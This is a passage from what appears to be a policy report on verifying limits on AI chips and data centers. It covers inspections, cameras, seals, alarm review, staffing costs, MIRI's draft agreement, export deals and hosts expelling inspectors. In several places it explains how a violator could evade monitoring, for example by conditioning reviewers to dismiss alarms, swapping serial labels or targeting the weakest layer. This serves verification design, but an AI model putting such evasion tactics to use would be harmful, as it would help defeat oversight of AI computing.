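The verifier also needs access to buildings elsewhere if the evidence points to them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows *challenge inspections* of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each country. The country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, during which officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. But a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that would begin with only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious,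 and other governments could treat it as a violation, but they still wouldn't know what was in the building.

For export controls, BIS could follow the same steps with a company and would not need a rival's consent to act after the last one. If the company's answer was unsatisfactory, BIS could withhold its next license well before there was enough evidence for a prosecution.

### Layers that fail together

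If three independent checks each have a 70% chance of detecting a diversion, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%, which is why a layered design is appealing. Baker describes a system with at least five layers against secret chip stocks. At least two cover each way of getting chips to a secret site, such as hidden production or removal from a data center. At least two more could find the site itself, and people with inside knowledge are another layer. Baker counts three layers against tampering with chips at declared sites: inspections, cameras and human sources.

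The multiplication is valid only if the checks fail independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance the host has found a trick that defeats all three. The overall chance of detection then falls from 97% to 78%, and adding more checks with the same weakness cannot raise it above 80%.

A single trick or failure can defeat several checks at once. Moving a serial number sticker onto a dummy, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case, would fool a label scanner at the portal, a camera and an inspector who only reads labels. A power cut could disable every camera that lacks a battery. If the host leaves 200 chips off the original register, the later records can all agree and still omit them. Adding a different kind of check, such as attestation, helps the verifier more than adding a fourth way to read the same label.

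By this standard, Baker's count is somewhat high. Baker includes both satellite pictures and challenge inspections among the ways to find a secret data center, but inspectors need a tip or a picture to know where to go, so if the satellites miss the building, the inspection may never happen.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, of which Baker is the lead author, defines a layer more strictly. Each layer has to be able to verify a whole agreement on its own. That means confirming that operators describe their computing accurately, that the computing follows the rules, that declared chips aren't doing anything else, and that no large group of chips is hidden. The paper proposes six layers:

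- security features built into the chips
- devices that sample the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, combined with rerunning parts of the declared work
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The paper leaves cameras off this list and treats them as one of 15 supplementary methods, which either cover too little or are clearly possible to evade. It does include tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, with inspections and perhaps cameras, but only to rule out hidden groups of chips. Perfect records of every chip's location would not show what the chips are computing, but they could be enough for export controls, which mainly concern location, or for an agreement that only capped the number of chips each country owned.

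A violator will look for the weakest part of the system. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false description of a training run but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data center, a sensible violator will build a hidden data center. The overall chance of detection is then about 40%, no matter how good the other checks are.

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so they could start first. They also help the technical layers, because someone who defeats a camera or a seal usually needs accomplices, who might report it. If 20 people know about a diversion and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With five people, it is 23%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but a host can prevent that by choosing a loyal crew and watching them closely. Interviews and whistleblower programs might then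 fail together.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Most alarms at a monitored site will be false. Suppose a site has 200 cameras, and each raises one false alarm a week that a person has to examine. At ten minutes each, the resulting 10,400 alarms a year would take about 1,730 hours to review, roughly one full-time job. But the alarms come at all hours, about 28 a day, and keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes at least four people.

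The bigger problem is that reviewers get bored. A reviewer who has seen 10,000 harmless alarms will expect the next one to be harmless too. Suppose that removing a server triggers an alarm 95% of the time, and that a careful reviewer recognizes 90% of those alarms as serious. The chance of noticing the removal is then about 86%. If the reviewer habitually dismisses four out of five alarms without looking properly, the chance drops to 17%. This drop would not appear in the equipment's reliability figures, because the cameras still work as well as before.

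If a reviewer dismissed alarms at random, ten removals would have an 85% chance of being noticed at least once. The real chance is lower because reviewers' habits follow patterns. A reviewer may learn that alarms in one aisle on Thursday nights come from the cleaners, and dismiss them all. A host could create this habit deliberately by sending cleaners there every Thursday for six months before taking anything.

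One defense is to let reviewers close an alarm only when another record explains it. For example, an alarm for an open rack door would need a matching maintenance declaration, and a plausible guess about who opened it would not be enough. The verifier can also mix in test alarms that it knows to be serious. Reviewing a hundred of these a year would take about 17 hours, and if reviewers dismissed 20 of them, the verifier would know that the reviews were unreliable.

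Reviewers could first check alarms that both a camera and a seal support, then review the others later that day. This would be safer than having software hide the others, which would reduce reviewers' workload but discard some real diversions. If cameras detect 95% of removals, seals detect 90%, and their failures are independent, at least one detects 99.5% of removals, but only 86% are detected by both.

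### How many inspectors

Two estimates from 2023 suggest that inspecting AI chips would take about as much work as inspecting nuclear material. Shavit assumed there were 10 million AI chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a verifier that wanted a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. That would take 232,000 chip checks a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the verifier would need 232 inspectors, compared with about 280 at the IAEA in 2021.

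Those figures are old, but Shavit's formula still works with newer ones. Epoch AI's estimates imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, below the 30 million Shavit assumed.

| Chips and training run | Checks a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit's 2023 assumptions | 232,000 | 232 |
| End-of-2025 chips, same run | 170,000 | 170 |
| End-of-2025 chips, run of 10²⁴ operations | 1.7 million | 1,700 |

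The last row uses MIRI's proposed limit, which would take about six times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021. The table's numbers double with every doubling of the world's computing power, so the chips sold during 2026 have already made them too low. They also depend on software that saves fingerprints of each training run. However, 1,000 checks a year is only four or five per working day, and inspectors who use attestation on installed chips could probably do many more.

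Baker compared the work with nuclear inspections. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and he estimated that its inspectors examined about 140,000 items a year during stocktaking. For AI, he assumed a future stock of 2.5 billion chips, of which a violator would need 10,000 to 100,000 for a year. Detecting such a violation would take 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. Baker concluded that the burden would be lower than that of nuclear inspections or roughly similar, meaning less than ten times as large.

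Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million chips. If 10,000 of them were missing, a verifier would need about 4,650 checks for a 90% chance of noticing. But under MIRI's limit, 1,000 missing chips matter, and noticing those would take about 46,500 checks. The host could return the chips after a 12-day run, so inspectors would need about 80 randomly timed rounds of checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching the absence. That makes 3.7 million checks a year, about twice the number from Shavit's formula, which relies on fingerprints that stay on the chips after the run.

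The checks also interrupt the chips' work. Baker estimated that the interruptions would cost at most 0.006% of gross world product, three times the figure for nuclear inspections. If each check takes 100 chips out of use for a day, as in Baker's estimate, 3.7 million checks would be equivalent to idling about a million chips all year, or $25 billion worth of hardware at $25,000 a chip. A quick attestation on a running server should be far less disruptive.

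None of these estimates includes permanent staff at the gates. Keeping four people on duty around the clock takes about 17 employees, so 200 monitored sites would need 3,400, twelve times the number of inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. At $200,000 each per year, including travel and housing, they would cost $680 million a year. The 3,700 inspectors needed for 3.7 million checks would cost $740 million at the same rate. Portal monitoring would therefore have slightly lower staffing costs, and it would detect a truckload of chips within minutes without interrupting the servers.

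Resident inspectors would be a cheaper option. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant, as Scher and colleagues note. Stationing two at each of 200 data centers would take 400 people. They couldn't watch the gates day and night, but they could answer alarms quickly and check the cameras, seals and a sample of the chips.

### Fewer, larger sites

The figure of 200 sites assumes that the world's AI chips are in data centers of about 100,000 each. In reality they are spread much more widely, and nobody knows exactly where. The cost of monitoring depends heavily on how many sites there are, because a small site needs a gate team too:

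| Chips at each site | Sites for 20 million chips | Gate staff | Yearly cost | Share of the chips' price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | 3,400 | $0.7 billion | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 34,000 | $6.8 billion | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 340,000 | $68 billion | 14% |

The table assumes one team of 17 people per site, at $200,000 per person. A very large site with several loading docks might need more people, and a small one could need fewer if it closed its gate at night. Even so, a company with 1,000 chips could hardly afford to spend 14% of the chips' price every year on staff to watch the entrance.

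Moving the chips would be much cheaper. A two-week move would cost the owner about $670 per chip in lost computing time at $2 an hour, a one-time cost equal to 2.7% of the purchase price. Transport and insurance would add to this, and the owner would have to rent space at the new site. The old building's power supply and cooling plant might go unused. A hospital or university that keeps its own servers to protect sensitive data would have to trust whoever runs the new site.

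Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their chips and use them remotely, which is already common in cloud computing. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move. Governments could offer cheap electricity at the monitored sites to encourage owners to move.

A country that concentrates its chips in a few known buildings can also lose them quickly in an attack. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because other countries could more easily disable the chips of a government that persisted in breaking the agreement. A host government is likely to see it as a serious drawback.

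### MIRI's draft agreement

The 2025 draft from Scher and colleagues combines most of these measures. It would ban any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Chips with that much computing power would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, above which a training run would require approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where training would be banned outright.

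Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, had fast connections between them or worked together on a task. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips would be over the limit, and so would three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, but two such servers would not. The missing server in the earlier example would therefore be legal to own outside a monitored site, but moving it without notice and approval would be a violation.

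This leaves a possible loophole, since someone could spread 1,000 H100s across 63 places with no more than 16 in each. The draft forbids splitting up chips to avoid the rules. It also limits the memory of an unmonitored group, as well as its speed, to make it harder to train a model across many small sites. Governments would have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales but wouldn't have to register every small sale, so someone who buys a few chips at a time might escape notice.

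Continuous verification at declared facilities could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If the verifier decided that its methods couldn't rule out banned training at a site, the host would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

The draft would also make the records easier to match. Inspectors could watch any transfer of chips between sites. A broken chip would count as a working one until the verifier certified that it had been destroyed, and nobody could salvage or sell its parts without permission. Operators could then no longer explain a missing chip by saying it had failed and gone to the recycler.

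The timetable is the least convincing part. The text of the agreement gives governments 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. An appendix allows two years to find the smallest of these groups, which seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that moving the chips could take longer than finding them, because some of the receiving data centers may not have been built yet.

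## Whether companies and governments would accept it

A verifier can install cameras and seals and post staff at the gates only if the host lets it in. MIRI's draft agreement assumes governments have already consented, but an operator has secrets to protect, and its government may have more. Both will want something in return for admitting outsiders.

### Secrets in the hall

The host has to reveal how many chips it has and where they are. A competitor could use the number to estimate how large a model the company can train, and a hostile state could use the addresses as a target list. Every verifier needs this information, but states have revealed comparable secrets before. According to Baker, nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons.

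Confidentiality rules could keep a company's hardware numbers from its competitors. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, notes that states' declarations to the IAEA are confidential, and suggests that AI developers might be more willing to submit hardware lists on the same terms. Such rules would do little to reassure the host in an agreement between two rivals, because the verifier may be the party the host is worried about.

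A host could also hide most of the list from the inspectors. It would combine each entry with a secret random number and hand over only a digital fingerprint of the result. The inspectors would pick 230 of the 10,000 entries, and the host would reveal only those. It couldn't change an entry after handing over the fingerprint, because the two would no longer match. Each visit would reveal more of the list, though. A site of this size might need 31 visits a year, after which the inspectors would have seen about half the entries.

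Cameras are a bigger problem because they record whatever is in front of them. A picture might show a customer's name on a screen, an unreleased server design or a visitor in uniform. The verifier can aim its cameras only at the rack doors, but narrow views leave more blind spots. The cameras could also blur faces and screens, but they would have to do this before signing the picture. If the host blurred the picture afterward, the signature would no longer match, and the host could use the blurring to hide a missing tray.

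The sharp original pictures could stay in the building, in a safe with one lock for the host and one for the verifier. The site would send out a short clip only when a camera raised an alarm. If each of 280 cameras raised one false alarm a week, the site would send about 40 clips a day instead of 800,000 pictures. The host and verifier would open the safe together when a clip looked suspicious. If the host refused to unlock it, the verifier would know about the refusal but would not see the pictures.

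Military work is the hardest secret to accommodate, and the simplest answer is to do it at a separate site. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. But a separate military site still needs monitoring. A country with a million AI chips that exempted 1% of them would have 10,000 unmonitored chips, enough to reach MIRI's proposed training limit in little more than a day. A possible compromise is to monitor only the gates, as at Votkinsk, where the inspectors never entered the plant. That would show whether chips had left, but not what they were computing.

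### Spying, sabotage and interruptions

Hosts have good reason to worry that monitoring equipment could be used to spy on them. In 1999, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the UN inspectors' remote camera network in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Avellar and Grunewald cite that same network as a precedent for monitoring data centers. Governments that remember this will want to take foreign cameras apart and inspect them before allowing them into a data center.

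Joint inspection can give the host some protection against hidden surveillance devices. Suppose the verifier delivers 300 identical cameras, and the host picks 20 at random to dismantle and keep. If the verifier has hidden microphones in 15 of them, the host has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of those 15. If only one camera has a microphone, the chance of picking it is under 7%. The host has the same difficulty finding a few altered cameras that the verifier has finding a few missing chips.

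The host can reduce the remaining risk by controlling what the cameras connect to. The cameras need no radio and no link to the servers' network. They could send signed but unencrypted pictures through a line the host controls, so the host could inspect everything before it leaves but couldn't alter it without being detected. A doctored camera might still hide a little data in the fine detail of a picture. Sabotage is easier to prevent. For example, a power sensor that clamps around a cable can measure the current but can't switch it off.

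Inspections also interrupt paying work. Suppose all 10,000 chips at a site are training one model, and each visit stops the run for ten minutes while inspectors test 230 chips at once. With 31 visits a year, the run would lose about five hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $100,000 a year, for chips worth $250 million. The interruptions would matter more to a cloud customer whose contract promises 99.99% availability, which allows only 53 minutes of downtime a year. The operator could move that customer's work to other chips before the test.

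Gate staff don't interrupt the servers, but they put foreigners on the host's soil. The host can escort them, limit their number and refuse individuals it suspects of spying. That right of refusal is easy to abuse. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the most experienced IAEA inspectors assigned to it. An agreement could limit how many people a host may reject in a year, or require it to accept a replacement within days.

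Some checks could be done at a neutral site, so inspectors wouldn't have to enter the hall. This is more useful for checking what a chip computes than for showing where it has been. Harack and colleagues propose a data center, verified by both sides, that would run checks on sensitive work without revealing its content. Each side would have to trust every machine in the building, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

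A state may believe that revealing enough to prove its compliance would make it less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the *transparency-security tradeoff*. The tradeoff is fairly mild if verifiers monitor only the location of chips, because they can count chips without seeing any code, data or models. A host that refuses even this may have concerns beyond protecting its trade secrets.

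### Who gains and who can refuse

Whether these remedies are good enough depends on what the host receives for accepting the remaining risk. There are three quite different bargains:

| Bargain | What the host gains | Who can refuse | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer abroad accepts monitoring to get chips | Chips it could not otherwise buy | The buyer or its government | The next shipment |
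| Rival governments monitor each other | Assurance about the other side | Either government, at any time | Possibly the whole agreement |
| A government monitors companies at home | Permission to operate, and perhaps easier exports | The company, through lobbying or the courts | Fines or closure |

Whether monitoring is accepted could depend on who is asked to accept it, even if the technology is almost identical. For example, a camera that a Qatari company accepts as a condition of sale might be unacceptable to the Chinese government.

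### Chips in exchange for access

The Gulf states have already accepted security terms in return for chips. On November 23, 2026, the United States agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers in Qatar run by American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) The deal sets requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis".

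The announcement doesn't specify what that monitoring involves, which could be anything from a report every six months to a camera in every aisle. But cost should not be an obstacle to hiring gate staff. If the chips were in three large sites, three teams of 17, one at each site, would cost about $10 million a year. The chips would be worth at least $7.5 billion at $25,000 each.

The chip deals have grown quickly. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) compares Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 each that Washington approved for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2025. Washington had previously blocked major exports to the Gulf for fear that the chips would reach China. Qatar, the Emirates and Israel also joined an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains on November 15, 2026. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as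 Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026) describes the declaration as setting out a "common understanding" and proposing five working groups. Joining it suggests political goodwill, but is a much smaller commitment than letting a foreign inspector search trucks.

An exporting country can also give up its bargaining power. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that on July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a license. The companies include the Emirati firm G42 and American firms such as Amazon and xAI. The department cited the country's help against Iran, its trade and its investments in the United States. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) says it is unclear what Washington got in return. Approval may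 carry security conditions, but a government that no longer reviews each large shipment has fewer chances to ask for more monitoring, such as new cameras.

A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). BIS could now make monitoring a condition of those licenses. Singapore, the first host government to react, said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

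The same rule covers rented computing, which Chinese companies could previously buy abroad with few restrictions. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a license to send chips to a data center if they know it will provide computing above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold works out to roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. An operator that has to prove it stays under the threshold will have to keep, and may have to show, detailed customer records, which reveal far more about those customers than a camera aimed at a rack door would.

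The rule exempts shipments to companies headquartered in the United States from the new license requirement for the five countries, as long as the exporter reports them. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, and a reason to accept reporting if the alternative is a license for every shipment. They appear to have said little in public about allowing cameras or resident inspectors into their data centers.

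Washington's approval of chip sales to China makes it harder to justify asking a Malaysian operator to pay for guards to keep chips out of China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said on November 19, 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These approvals also give a Chinese company with a license less reason to accept intrusive terms from anyone. Allowing these sales while guarding against smuggling can be consistent if the approved chips are less powerful or the buyers less worrying.

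### The case against tracking American chips

Critics fear that buyers will turn to foreign suppliers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes this case against the original Chip Security Act. It argues that tracking features could make American chips look like instruments of American regulation and let foreign suppliers present themselves as neutral. It points out that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worried about American control through its software.

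CSIS also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device backed by the National Security Agency in the 1990s, whose keys the government could obtain. European and Asian firms responded by marketing alternatives as private, and American companies lost business.

These comparisons are a better argument against hidden features in chips than against cameras in data centers. The Clipper chip gave the government a way to read private messages, while a camera aimed at a rack door reveals nothing about the data inside. A country that doesn't want the F-35 can buy a European fighter, but a company that wants the most advanced AI chips has few suppliers outside the United States. This could change as Chinese chips improve, so the United States may have more bargaining power now than it will in five years.

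China has already objected to suspected location features. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that someone could track users' locations through the chips or disable the chips remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that there were any backdoors.

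Nvidia's position reflects that it sells both to governments that want chips tracked and to customers that don't. Its monitoring software is optional, and its representatives have told a member of Congress that tracking is feasible, but only in private. CSIS describes the large American chip makers as cautious in public, neither opposing nor endorsing the Chip Security Act. Site monitoring might suit them better than tracking features built into chips, because they could truthfully tell worried customers that the chips themselves report nothing.

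CSIS proposes giving buyers who volunteer for verification easier access to American technology, instead of requiring every chip to report its location. Honest operators would probably like this, and it could spread good practice. A front company planning to resell its chips would not volunteer, so the scheme would work only if refusing also made it harder to buy chips in large quantities.

### Monitoring between rivals

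If two rival governments agreed to monitor each other's data centers without trading chips, each would accept inspectors at its own sites in order to send inspectors to the other's. By Epoch AI's estimates, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 9% of the world total. The United States had far more, so Chinese inspectors would see much more of American industry than American inspectors would see of China's. Some American companies would object even if their government accepted the arrangement.

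The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for allowing foreign inspectors into private American companies. International inspectors visit American chemical plants under the treaty, and if a company turns them away, the government can seek a warrant. But the American law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exception for data centers could exempt from inspection the ones that a rival most wants to see.

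Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly committed to anything like continuous data center monitoring. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November, joined by Vladimir Putin, but *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reported no concrete breakthroughs. The leaders' joint declaration referred in broad terms to reducing nuclear risks. A policy adviser quoted in *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin* (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026) said Beijing's priority was to steer the meeting away from specifics.

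China's official statements are consistent with either refusing or accepting monitoring. On August 19, 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson asked all parties to respect countries' "digital sovereignty" and called for a fair system of global AI governance (Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026)). A government could easily cite digital sovereignty to keep inspectors out. But the spokesperson was responding to American pressure on countries to choose between partnerships, and the H20 complaint was also about something one-sided. China might object less to monitoring that applied equally to American data centers, although it has not promised this so far.

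Officials could reasonably start by using the safety channel to discuss small technical questions, such as what evidence would convince each side that a camera contained no microphone. They could answer many of these by testing equipment in an empty building, without first agreeing to limit AI.

### Monitoring at home

A government has the most power over companies on its own territory. It can require a list of chips, send inspectors and close a site that refuses them. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that some of the tools designed for treaties would be excessive for domestic companies, which tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break the law. A register, seals on spare trays and surprise visits might be enough, without the full gate team needed to monitor a hostile state.

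Companies would gain little directly from domestic monitoring. They might welcome it if it replaced several overlapping reports, or if a clean record earned them faster export licenses. Otherwise they would probably oppose it as a cost that foreign competitors don't bear. The Chip Security Act wouldn't settle the matter, since it covers exported chips and wouldn't place monitors at data centers in the United States.

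The danger of abuse is greater when a government monitors data centers in its own country, because it can arrest the people it sees on camera. Footage meant for counting server trays could reveal which journalists or opposition groups visit a hosting company. A law could ban the use of footage for other purposes, require a warrant to identify anyone, and order deletion after 90 days. These rules would be valuable mainly where courts are independent.

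Krawec rates mandatory hardware lists as having low feasibility internationally, because no global body has the power to demand them. A national government already has that power, so it could require them domestically first. A domestic program would show how often seals fail, how long checks take and what operators object to, though it wouldn't reassure a rival, which has no reason to believe another state's inspectors.

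### When a host ends access

States have tolerated resident inspectors and cameras for decades, but they have also removed them. In June 2022, the IAEA's governing board criticized Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran took down 27 of the agency's cameras. Most were part of the extra monitoring Iran had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, and about 40 others stayed in place. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that within three to four weeks it would be unable to maintain continuity of knowledge.

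In February 2021, before the cameras were removed, Iran began keeping the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. The main weakness of storing images on site to protect a host's secrets is that the host can let the cameras run and still withhold everything they record. A verifier could reduce this risk by insisting that at least the alarms and a regular signal from each camera be sent off site immediately.

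When the IAEA later reinstalled some cameras, it couldn't reconstruct what had happened without them. Iran had been making centrifuges in the meantime, and the agency no longer knew how many there were. Chips would be easier to account for after a gap in monitoring because inspectors start with a list. At two minutes a chip, 40 inspectors could recheck a site of 100,000 in about two weeks. They would then know which chips were missing, but not whether the others had been used to train a banned model during the gap.

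Russia ended access more gradually. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Both sides stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to restart them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. After the inspections stopped, the United States could still count Russian missile silos by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. A verifier shut out of data centers could likewise photograph the buildings but not the racks.

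Because the pandemic had already paused inspections, Russia could keep inspectors out by not letting them return. An agreement on AI chips should therefore state when any pause in inspections ends, and require remote cameras to keep running while inspectors can't travel.

When a host ends inspectors' access, other governments at least learn that something has changed and when, which they might not if it removed chips in secret. How strongly this suggests cheating depends on how often honest hosts also end access. Suppose other governments think there is a 5% chance that a host is cheating. If half of all cheating hosts end access in a given year but only 2% of honest ones do, ending access raises that chance to 57%. If 20% of honest hosts end access because of wars, trade disputes or disease, the chance rises only to 12%.

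A clear signal is also of little use if nobody acts on it. In December 2002, North Korea disabled the IAEA's cameras and expelled its inspectors. Other governments had almost four years to respond, but they failed to prevent North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

Governments might have only hours to respond if a host expels inspectors, because the host doesn't need to move its AI chips. At the speeds used earlier, 100,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours, and 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. Governments would therefore have to agree on their response in advance. For example, they could treat any loss of access lasting more than a day as a violation, unless the host switched off the chips while the two sides settled their dispute. The response is simpler for export controls, because BIS can stop the next shipment.

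### How researchers judge the politics

Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about the technology but cautious about the politics. They mainly argue that access to data centers can often substitute for new technology, and MIRI's *Summary* says that inspections and cameras could begin "almost immediately". This makes the proposal useful in an emergency, when there isn't time for five years of research, but the quickest method also requires the host to grant the most access.

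One proposal is to use export controls to keep AI chips in a few countries, so that fewer governments have to consent to monitoring. That makes negotiations simpler, but governments restricted by the controls may come to them resentful. China would probably ask for some relief from the controls as part of any deal.

Baker asks whether each obstacle is worse than one that nuclear negotiators overcame. He concludes that the foreseeable obstacles would be manageable if researchers first developed secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and if governments set up a limited monitoring system that they could expand quickly once they wanted to. Each of the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the two superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones.

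The history is encouraging, but Baker considers each obstacle separately, and an agreement has to overcome all of them. If there were five obstacles and governments had an independent 80% chance of overcoming each, they would have a 33% chance of overcoming all five. The chances probably aren't independent, since a government that badly wants an agreement will push through several objections at once. Baker also concedes that states may currently accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security tends to be a lower priority. He expects this could change as the risks become more pressing.

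MIRI and Harack and colleagues give different timelines for different tasks. MIRI's "almost immediately" refers to finding and counting chips, which requires no knowledge of what they compute. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their timeline also rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover. A plan that works under those conditions should be acceptable to more hosts, though they would have to wait longer for it.

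Their report judges several types of agreement to be verifiable today, including, within political limits, one in which a state supplies another with AI chips. The supplying state has to find the risk of misuse tolerable, which is roughly what Washington decided about Qatar. The Qatar deal could also provide the small first system that Baker recommends. BIS could ask one of the American operators there to put cameras and seals in a single data hall for a year and let Qatari engineers take any of the equipment apart.
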